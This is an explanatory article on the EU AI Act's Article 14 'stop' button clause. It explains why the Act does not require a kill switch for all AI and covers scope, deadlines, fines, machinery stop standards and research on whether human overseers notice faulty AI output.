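# The EU AI Act's "stop button" rule and the claim that it requires a kill switch for all AI

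## What the AI Act says about stopping an AI system

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It does not require a kill switch for all AI, although Article 14(4)(e), which mentions a "stop" button, is commonly described that way. That clause covers only the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, allows "a similar procedure" in place of a button, and does not apply before 2 December 2027. The Act leaves open whether the people overseeing a high-risk system must always be able to halt it completely, or whether a lesser power to intervene is sometimes enough.

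People use "kill switch" to mean halting one application, shutting down a model on its developer's servers, or an authority's order to take a product off the market. Article 14 concerns halting one application. Other provisions cover orders against products, and they use their own terms. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a "recall" as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, and a "withdrawal" as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

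### Which AI systems the rule covers

The Act sorts AI by risk. Article 5 bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and the scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Article 50 adds transparency duties for certain other systems, including generators of synthetic images and text. Most remaining AI, such as spam filters, faces little more than a general duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI. The stop clause in Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not require a spam filter to have a stop button. The Act does not cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use.

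The Act also distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models. A system is a working product that takes in input and infers from it how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the large language model behind it is a model. The Act regulates these models in a separate chapter, and Article 14 applies only to systems. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model, the tool must meet Article 14, but that article does not require the model's developer to make the model itself stoppable. The two firms must still agree in writing on the information and technical access the toolmaker needs to comply.

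Under the Act, the toolmaker is the *provider*, meaning anyone who develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. An employer that uses the tool to screen applicants is the *deployer*, meaning anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways an AI system can become high-risk. The first applies to products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product before sale. A typical example is software that reads scans as part of a medical device. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now excludes AI that serves only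 convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

Article 14, on human oversight, applies to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. Cars and aircraft are in Section B. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a handful of the Act's articles apply to Section B, and Article 14 is not one of them. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the AI in an industrial robot no longer falls under Article 14 by way of product law. Instead, the Commission must add to the EU's Machinery Regulation requirements that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Even within Section A, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where equivalent product rules can replace parts of Articles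 9 to 15.

An AI system can also be classed as high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses by area: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk on this ground, whatever technology it uses.

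A place in Annex III does not quite settle the matter, because Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must be meant for one of four modest jobs:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
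- preparing the ground for an assessment.

A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify for the exemption from high-risk classification, but no tool that profiles people can. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system, and hand over the documentation if an authority asks.

### The wording of Article 14

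The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text in force since 27 July 2026. The Omnibus changed many parts of the Act but did not change this article's wording. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose of this oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.

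Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider can build them into the system, where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. So a stop control might be a button on a screen, or it might be partly organisational. For example, a hospital could receive instructions for taking a triage tool offline and sorting patients by hand in the meantime.

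Under paragraph 4, the system must reach the deployer in such a way that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
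- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

All five points describe abilities. Point (e) does not specify when to press the button or require anyone to watch the system constantly.

The Act does not define "intervene", which ordinarily covers changing what a system does while it keeps running, for example by blocking one action or taking over one decision. "Interrupt" means that the system stops. Because the Act also allows a "similar procedure", the provider does not have to install a physical button. A software command or a documented switch to manual operation could be enough, as long as it brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define "safe state" either, but the term most naturally means a condition in which the halted system causes no new danger. A recruitment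 tool is easy to halt safely, since the applications stay where they are and a person reads them. For a system that controls water pumps, cutting the power may itself be dangerous.

### Who has to be able to use the control

Even a well-designed stop control may go unused if staff are afraid to use it. The Act addresses this through duties on deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. A clerk who needs a manager's signature before pressing the stop button probably lacks that authority. Deployers otherwise remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

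Article 26 also imposes a duty to stop, which Article 14 does not. A deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. A stricter duty applies to police forces that use AI to identify a suspect from recorded footage. If a court or other competent authority refuses the authorisation they need, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

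### How the clause changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission's original proposal for the Act, published in April 2021, already required that overseers be able to intervene in a high-risk system or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. It did not mention a safe state, and it qualified its list of overseers' abilities with the words "as appropriate to the circumstances".

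In its amendments of 14 June 2023, the European Parliament (2024) added that the procedure should let the system halt in a "safe state". The same clause made an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm performance, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. Parliament passed the whole package of amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* procedure file.

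Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to the chronology at European Sources Online. The "stop button" clause in the final Act keeps the reference to a safe state but drops the exception. The opening of paragraph 4 now includes the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

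### Whether a full halt must always be possible

On the lenient reading, the "or" in point (e) gives the provider a choice. A system complies if its overseer can intervene in its operation, and the stop button and safe halt apply only to the alternative, interrupting the system. The qualifier in paragraph 4 supports this reading because it covers all five abilities, and so seems to require a full stop only where one suits the system. It also helps that paragraph 4 contains nothing as specific as paragraph 5, under which a deployer of remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some law enforcement and border uses. The European Commission's short summary of the article, which has no legal force, also favours the lenient reading. It mentions the ability to monitor, interpret and override a system, but not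 the ability to stop it.

On the strict reading, the "or" gives the overseer a choice between intervening and interrupting, so the provider has to make both possible, just as a shop that enables customers to pay by card or in cash has to accept both. Point (d) supports this reading. It already covers overriding and reversing the output, so point (e) would add little if intervention alone could satisfy it. A defender of the lenient reading can reply that (d) is about outputs and (e) is about a running process. That reply is fair for a machine but weaker for a program that only produces outputs. The deployer's duty to suspend a risky system also supports the strict reading, because it makes most sense if the deployer can stop the system.

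Parliament proposed an exception for cases where stopping the system would make matters worse, but the final text omits it. The omission seems to favour the strict reading, though it proves little if the negotiators dropped the exception because "appropriate and proportionate" already covered those cases.

On balance, the strict reading fits the words better. Under that reading, proportionality determines what form the halt takes and how fast it must work. A provider would still have a reasonable argument against the strict reading, based on the word "appropriate", if halting its system would cause more harm than letting it run. No court has applied the clause. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which could narrow the disagreement but would not bind a court.

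### Fines and dates

Article 16 obliges providers to make their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. Under the amended Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a provider that breaches Article 16 or a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million faces at most €300,000. The Omnibus extended this lower limit to somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps". The authority must also consider the circumstances of each case, including how serious the breach was, whether the firm was negligent, and what it did to limit the harm.

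National authorities will handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible instead when the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, with exceptions that include AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure.

The AI Act's rules on stop controls do not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the preamble, the legislators delayed the requirements because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the bodies that supervise and assess AI systems, which together made compliance more burdensome than the legislators had expected.

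If a system is already on the market when the requirements start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and whose design never changes significantly could run for years without Article 14 applying to it. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

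## Checking the claim that the EU requires a kill switch for all AI

Clear printed examples of this claim are hard to find. German newspapers and trade sites often wrote about emergency switches for AI in 2026, but the headlines that most resemble the claim are about proposals from outside the EU. The claim can also spread through conversation, social media and broadcasts, which leave few traces that anyone can date and compare with the law, so it is unclear how common the misreading is.

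### What publications have written

The closest match is an English-language compliance guide, not a news report. *AI Kill Switch*, published in April 2026, quotes the stop clause and calls it "the kill switch requirement, codified into law". The guide correctly ties the requirement to high-risk systems, giving credit scoring, employment decisions, critical infrastructure and biometric identification as examples.

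The guide is less precise than the Act in two places. Its full title refers to shutting down "a model in production", which is normal usage among engineers, but Article 14 is about systems. The guide also says that overseers "intervene in or interrupt" the system by pressing the stop button. In the Act, the button applies only to interrupting, and the lenient reading of Article 14 depends on that. A reader who remembers the phrase "kill switch requirement" but forgets the words "high-risk" could wrongly conclude that the EU requires a kill switch for all AI.

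The closest German example is Dobler's *Nadella* (2026), an October 2026 article about Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. According to its headline, the emergency brake ("Notbremse") for AI models belongs in the hands of the "Betreiber", or operators. The teaser offers an explanation of what Nadella demands of companies and "was die EU schon vorschreibt" ("what the EU already requires"). Someone who skims those lines could conclude that EU law already requires an emergency brake for AI models, although neither line contains that claim. The mistake is easier to make because "Betreiber" is also the word for a deployer in the official German text of the AI Act, *Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2024).

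Other coverage doesn't clearly distinguish AI systems from AI models, though it doesn't mention a switch. According to the teaser of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Regeln in Europa* (2026), Brussels uses the AI Act to regulate the development of AI models. That is true of one chapter of the Act, but the high-risk rules concern AI systems and their uses.

Some German reporting described the state of the law well. In May, Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that negotiators had agreed to weaken some duties for industry and postpone them considerably. Bergt (2026) covered the rules that took effect on 2 August in the taz newspaper article *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, explaining that AI-generated content must now be recognisable as such, that users must be told when they are dealing with an AI, and that other important rules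 would come later. A photo caption in that article put the remaining rules a year away, but Article 14 was at least sixteen months away.

### Where the confusion may come from

Nobody appears to have traced the claim to its origin, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

One likely source of the claim is a resolution that the European Parliament passed on 16 February 2017, before the AI Act, asking the Commission to propose civil-law rules on robots. Its annex included a model "licence" under which designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that fit reasonable design objectives. The resolution was not binding, and Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose EU laws of this kind. But in January 2017, when the plan was still at the committee stage, some English-language headlines presented it as a European call for compulsory kill switches on robots.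 People who remember those headlines and later hear that the EU has passed an AI law containing a "stop" button could easily assume that the law put the 2017 plan into effect. However, the annex was about robots in general, while Article 14 of the AI Act is about high-risk AI, much of which is office software.

The German word "Not-Aus" may add to the confusion. It means "emergency off" and is the everyday name for the red button on a factory machine, which anyone nearby can press. The word suggests a single physical device that cuts the power. The German version of Article 14 instead uses "Stopptaste" (stop key). This control need not be a button, and it is meant for the people overseeing the system, not just anyone nearby.

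The 2026 headlines probably did more, because they put the same few words in front of many readers within months. The headline of Express' *KI-Chef warnt* (2026), from 11 June, appears to quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying "Wir brauchen einen Not-Aus" ("We need an emergency off switch"). The article reports that Amodei wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI, but it does not quote him using the word "Not-Aus", and it does not mention the EU. Express states at the end that it produced the text with the help of AI. In September, Rhein-Zeitung published *Kalifornien könnte Notschalter für KI vorschreiben* (2026) ("California could mandate an emergency switch for AI"). A reader who forgets "California" or "could" may well attribute the plan to the EU.

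A declaration made in Paris in November brought the vocabulary of the AI Act into the same discussion. *Pariser KI-Erklärung* (2026), by the southern German IT firm ctsd, says that eight states and several AI companies agreed to kill switches for "Hochrisiko-Modelle", or high-risk models. The AI Act has no such category, although it classes some general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". ctsd does say that the declaration is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court.

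*Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a press release published that month by the German digital industry association Bitkom, also refers to "all AI systems", reporting that 92% of people want an emergency off switch for them. The survey covered 1,006 people aged 16 and over, and support exceeded 90% in every age group, according to *Not-Aus für KI* in the trade magazine manage it. In the same survey, 85% wanted stricter rules for especially capable AI. The results show that a large majority want something close to what the claim describes, but they are not evidence that the law requires it or that people believe it does.

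People can also mistake threats of punishment for a kill switch requirement. *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen* (2026), an article in the Austrian tabloid Heute, reports that the European Commission warned OpenAI and other companies to get their models under control or face bans. Such a ban would be a public authority's order to a company, and the authority could issue it whether or not the model had a stop button.

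### Five questions to ask

Readers can check any version of the claim by asking five questions. For Article 14, the answers are these:

1. Which AI does the rule cover? Only high-risk AI systems.
2. Who must act? The provider has to make human oversight possible, and the deployer has to assign capable people to it.
3. What does the control halt? One AI system in use.
4. Who may halt it? The people whom the deployer has put in charge of oversight.
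5. From when? 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The fourth question is often the quickest way to sort a headline. In the Express article, governments would have the power to stop AI, so the article cannot be about Article 14. The third question helps identify reports that shift from discussing a system to discussing the model behind it. If the answer to the first question is "all AI", the report is either wrong about the AI Act or describing another measure.

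### Four cases

An ordinary spam filter needs no stop control under Article 14 because it is not high-risk. Some spam filters are not even AI systems under the Act. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a filter that blocks every message containing a listed word. A filter that learns from examples is probably an AI system, but it is still not high-risk. It would be high-risk if a company sold it to weed out job applications, because the Act classifies systems by the purpose their provider intends. An ordinary filter that misplaces an applicant's email is not a recruitment tool.

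A consumer chatbot is harder to classify, partly because people use its name for both the product and the model. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI Kompakt AI Act* (2024), an explainer from a German network of AI experts, lists ChatGPT as an example of a general-purpose model, although in the Act's terms it is a system. Neither label makes it high-risk. Since August 2026, the provider of a chatbot for everyday questions has had to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. Article 14 does not require the provider to supply a stop control, although users can close the window and the company can switch the service off.

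Suppose, though, that an employer starts pasting CVs into the chatbot and asking it to rank the candidates. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company is treated as a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. It is debatable whether a few improvised prompts amount to such a change. If the employer sets the chatbot up as its regular screening tool, the argument for treating the employer as a provider is much stronger, and a provider would have to comply with Article 14.

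The third case is a CV-screening tool that a software company builds on another firm's general-purpose model. The stop clause applies to the tool but not to the model. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page uses nearly the same example, with a bank as the deployer.

In a typical design, the bank's tool sends each CV, with instructions, to the model on the developer's servers, then turns the text it gets back into a score or a place in a ranking. Suppose the recruiter in charge of oversight notices that the tool is giving low scores to everyone with a career break, and presses stop. This halts the bank's use of the tool in a safe state. The tool sends no more CVs to the model, marks the unfinished ranking as invalid and leaves the applications in a queue for colleagues to read.

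The model is still running and answering requests from its developer's other customers, perhaps a law firm that summarises contracts and a shop with a customer-service chatbot. Other employers may also still be using the recruitment tool, since the bank's overseer controls only the bank's use of it. If the fault affects every customer, the toolmaker has to deal with it, and a market surveillance authority could order the tool off the market. That order would apply to the tool, so the model could keep serving everyone else.

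The model's developer could stop the tool by cutting off the toolmaker's access or shutting down the model. But Article 14 does not require the developer to do either, and the bank's overseer cannot force it to. A sudden loss of the model might leave the tool with an incomplete ranking, so the toolmaker has good reason to plan for it.

Whether anyone must provide a stop control depends heavily on how the AI is used. For example, a student might download an open-weight model and practise Spanish with it on a laptop that the model's developer does not control. This is not a high-risk use, and private use does not make the student a deployer. Nobody has a duty to provide a stop control in this case, although the student can close the program at any time.

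If a company uses the same download to build a hiring tool for its own staff, the tool is high-risk. The company is both provider and deployer, and it needs a control that halts the tool. Using that control does not affect the student's copy or anyone else's. The original developer could not halt those copies either, so if a law did require a kill switch for all AI, it would be unclear who was supposed to operate it.

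### How far the headline can be defended

Someone could fairly object that this test is too literal, because "all AI" exaggerates the reach of a rule that does apply widely. There are many high-risk uses, and developers increasingly build general-purpose models into the software for them. Companies that don't think of themselves as AI companies may also be affected. Elektronikpraxis' *EU AI Act betrifft weit mehr deutsche Unternehmen als angenommen* (2026) warned that firms using standard software with built-in AI functions can fall under the high-risk rules.

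The objection is right about the number of companies involved. In practice, the rule could also reach beyond its legal scope. A software maker that sells one product to recruiters and to other customers may find it cheaper to give everyone the same stop control than to maintain two versions. The rule will also affect some model developers whose models it does not cover, because toolmakers need information and technical access from them.

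The claim is still wrong to say "all" AI. According to Trend Micro's *Riegel vor ungebremste Nutzung der AI*, most AI systems in use today are not high-risk. This is a security vendor's judgement, not a count, but it fits how the Act defines "high-risk".

The objection is even weaker on the term "kill switch" if readers take it to mean a way to turn off the underlying model. Suppose 500 companies each build a high-risk tool on the same general-purpose model. On the strict reading of Article 14, there would be 500 stop controls, each of which halts one company's tool. If every overseer used theirs at once, the model would still be available to everyone else.

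"Requires" is also premature, because the duty does not apply until December 2027. The headline "EU to require stop controls for high-risk AI from December 2027" would have the correct scope and first date, but it would still depend on the strict reading of the rule.

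## What a working stop control requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the goal of a stop control, which is to halt the system in a safe state, but doesn't specify how to build one. Most of the useful methods come from machine builders, who have worked on the problem for decades. These methods only partly apply to software, because a program's earlier outputs can still have effects after it halts, while a stopped machine usually does no further harm.

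### What the control stops, and in what state

A designer first has to decide what belongs to "the system". For a CV-screening tool, the system might be the ranking program alone, or also the software that emails rejections to candidates. If the stop control halts only the ranking program, the email software may keep sending rejections based on rankings that the recruiter already distrusts.

Factories have the same problem with linked machines. The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, requires stop controls on machines that work together to be able to stop related equipment as well if its continued operation may be dangerous. A software designer can apply a similar test by tracing each output to the last point where it takes effect without a person's involvement and checking that the stop control reaches that point.

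The safe state depends on what the system does. A conveyor belt is usually safe when it stands still, but a robot arm that loses power may drop its load. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires that no moving part or held piece fall or fly off, and it allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary. For autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle on a building site, a remote supervisor may be able to move the machine to "a safe position and a safe state". That option matters if the vehicle would otherwise block an emergency exit.

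Some safe states are temporary. Job applications can wait in a queue only until the hiring deadline approaches. A hospital that switches off a triage tool is safe only while its nurses can keep up with the patients.

### Halting at once or in stages

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* and Schneider Electric both describe them for customers. The last column of this table is only an analogy, because the standard concerns power to motors and the AI Act does not use its categories.

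| Stop category | In a machine | Loose parallel in a recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | End the program immediately, even in the middle of a ranking |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Accept no new applications, save or discard the current one, then shut down |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep the power on | Pause the tool and keep it ready to resume |

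A category 0 stop relies on the fewest working parts, but a heavy blade without power may spin for longer than one slowed by a motor. A category 1 stop uses the motor to slow the blade, so it depends on the control system for a little longer. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the machine depends on its controls for the whole stoppage, and the Machinery Regulation therefore requires such stops to be monitored. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, permits only categories 0 and 1.

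For most office software, the category 1 pattern seems the best default, because an abrupt end can leave half-written records and a paused program might resume by mistake. But an orderly shutdown can get stuck, so the designer should set a time limit after which the program ends regardless.

### Who may trigger the halt, and what takes over

Emergency stops on machines are designed to be easy to find and use. iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, which summarises an older edition of ISO 13850, lists design points that include a red actuator on a yellow background and measures against accidental presses. The Machinery Regulation also requires that people can operate controls "without hesitation or loss of time". If a machine has several control positions, using one must disable the others, except for their stop controls.

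Emergency stops are designed to make restarting a machine harder than stopping it. Releasing the stop must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. An employer could do the same with a recruitment tool by letting every trained overseer halt it, but allowing a restart only after someone has looked into the fault. This would cause some needless stoppages, which would do little harm in recruitment but more in a hospital, where a designer might prefer that overseers take over individual cases before stopping the whole system.

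A stop can also be triggered automatically. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if the machinery detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Similarly, a recruitment tool could pause itself when nobody has checked a sample of its rankings that day. A person must still be able to stop the system, as Article 14 requires.

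Someone or something then has to take over the work. If a tool handles 1,200 applications an hour and a person needs five minutes for each, the employer needs 100 people to keep pace. In practice the employer will have to let the queue grow, so it should decide beforehand which deadlines can move. Otherwise the overseer will be under pressure to leave the system running despite doubts about it.

### Testing and logging the halt

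To test a stop button, the tester needs to press it under a normal workload, time the halt, check that connected software has also stopped, and see whether staff can start the fallback. The test should be repeated with the network down, because a stop button on a web page is useless if the page won't load. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that a power or connection failure not prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command.

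The log should record who stopped the system and when, which outputs came just before the stop, and who approved the restart. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must make it possible to trace interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after the upload. For software-based safety systems, data on safety-related decisions must remain available for one year. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If the program makes or supports decisions, the log also shows which results someone now has to check.

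### What EU machinery law requires

Long before the AI Act, the 2006 Machinery Directive required machines to have emergency stops, with two narrow exemptions, as Motor Control Warehouse notes. The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

Under the Regulation, a normal stop brings the machine safely to a complete standstill and then cuts the energy supply to its moving parts, while an operational stop leaves the energy on. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The second exemption resembles Parliament's unsuccessful proposal for Article 14.

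The Regulation also describes emergency stops as a "backup" to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. Vehicles are an example of why other safeguards are needed. The general rules on stopping do not apply to a machine's travelling function, which has its own braking requirements. An autonomous vehicle must either stay inside a protected zone or carry sensors that detect people, animals and other obstacles, and the risk assessment may call for both. If the vehicle needs a remote supervisory function, it must not be able to run with that function switched off.

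EUROGIP explains that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, because the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from Article 14's direct scope. Under the provision in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must instead add requirements to machinery law that cover human oversight and reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) reads the change as affecting how authorities and manufacturers assess AI-enabled machinery, but not as immediately creating new obligations for all machines.

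An AI-controlled industrial robot therefore already needs an emergency stop, while a recruitment tool does not yet need a stop control. Machinery law still has no equivalent of the AI Act's provisions on the overseer's judgement, such as the one on over-reliance on a system's output.

### Two illustrations

The figures in both examples are invented to show how a delay turns into harm.

Illustration 1 is a robot vehicle moving at 2 metres per second. Its controls take 0.5 seconds to respond, and it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. After the overseer presses the button, the vehicle travels 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre before the brakes act. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 metres. The vehicle therefore travels 1.5 metres in total after the press.

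If the overseer needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and react, the vehicle covers another 3 metres first, so the human delay accounts for two-thirds of the 4.5-metre total. Better brakes could save at most half a metre, whereas a sensor that applies the brakes itself would remove most of the 3 metres. At twice the speed, the total would rise to 10 metres, because the braking distance quadruples.

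If a recruitment tool processes 1,200 applications an hour and a recruiter notices a fault 45 minutes after it began, the tool has already produced 900 suspect results. A halt that takes ten seconds adds about three more, so the speed of the button hardly matters in this case.

Pressing stop leaves all 900 results in place. Checking them at two minutes each takes 30 hours, and some candidates may already have received rejections. The power to override or reverse outputs, in Article 14(4)(d), therefore matters as much here as the stop button in point (e). The employer can make that power more useful by holding every rejection for a day before sending it, which would have kept all 900 results reversible without awkward letters to candidates.

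### Whether overseers notice in time

Most of the harm in both illustrations comes from the delay before anyone acts. Several experiments have measured whether people catch or correct faulty AI output. None of those described here gave participants a stop button, so they are evidence about whether people notice a fault, which has to happen before they would press one.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, so participants could find it only by reading the code, reasoning about the requirements or running their own tests. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

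A visible failure helped participants only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These laboratory samples were small, with only six people in the second group, but the results give reason to doubt that an overseer who has watched a system work well all morning will catch its first hidden mistake.

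A biased recommendation can also change the overseer's own choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés in 1,526 scenarios, choosing three of five candidates each time. They selected white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

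The Commission's research service found a more complicated pattern among professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, studied 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, either alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both.

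These professionals often ignored the AI. Even when its overall grades differed by two points, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. But they followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, and the generic AI's advice shifted their choices against women and Italians, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The result is inconsistent with blind trust, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe it as aversion to algorithms. It is still a problem for oversight, because the participants did not reliably reject the bad advice.

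### Whether oversight duties create false assurance

Critics fear that a named overseer and a stop button will reassure people while faults continue. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably subject to others. The warning in the Commission experiment suggests that awareness may achieve little. EU Policy Lab (2025), presenting that experiment for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

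Defenders of oversight can reply that many of these overseers worked under poor conditions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, treats a human in the loop as weak evidence of control unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. That standard is demanding, but some evidence suggests that better conditions help.

The evidence that expertise and training help is fairly good. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. The overall rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, after participants saw how their first solutions had done. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, people who took a test of their unconscious associations before screening résumés were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not match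 common stereotypes about race and status.

People also seem less prone to automation bias when they know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. However, experience does not fully protect against the bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

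Oversight can also improve on what an AI does alone. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters' selections from AI recommendations scored 0.791 for gender fairness, while the recommendations themselves scored at most 0.699. Recruiters searching by hand scored slightly higher, at 0.813, and combining the two methods gave the fairest results.

The evidence is weakest for interface design. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the display people use to check the work of a web-browsing AI agent. The 12 participants in the final study found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability".

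A person's authority to stop the system is harder to test, but the interviews that followed the Commission experiment suggest that formal permission is not enough. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer advice on when to override the AI. An employer that wants people to use the stop control should therefore write down conditions for using it and make clear that nobody will be penalized for wrongly stopping the system.

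The critics are right that oversight can't rely on awareness alone. Their evidence shows that a provider or deployer has to check whether oversight works, not that oversight is futile. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers practical questions for this check, including whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust rankings outside predefined exceptions. An employer could also plant a few known errors among the tool's results and measure how long its overseers take to find them. In the recruitment illustration, cutting that time from 45 minutes to 15 would leave 300 results to review instead of 900.

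### Where the European standard and guidelines stand

Companies would normally look to a harmonised standard for such details. These European technical standards are voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to one, a product that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one for the AI Act, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

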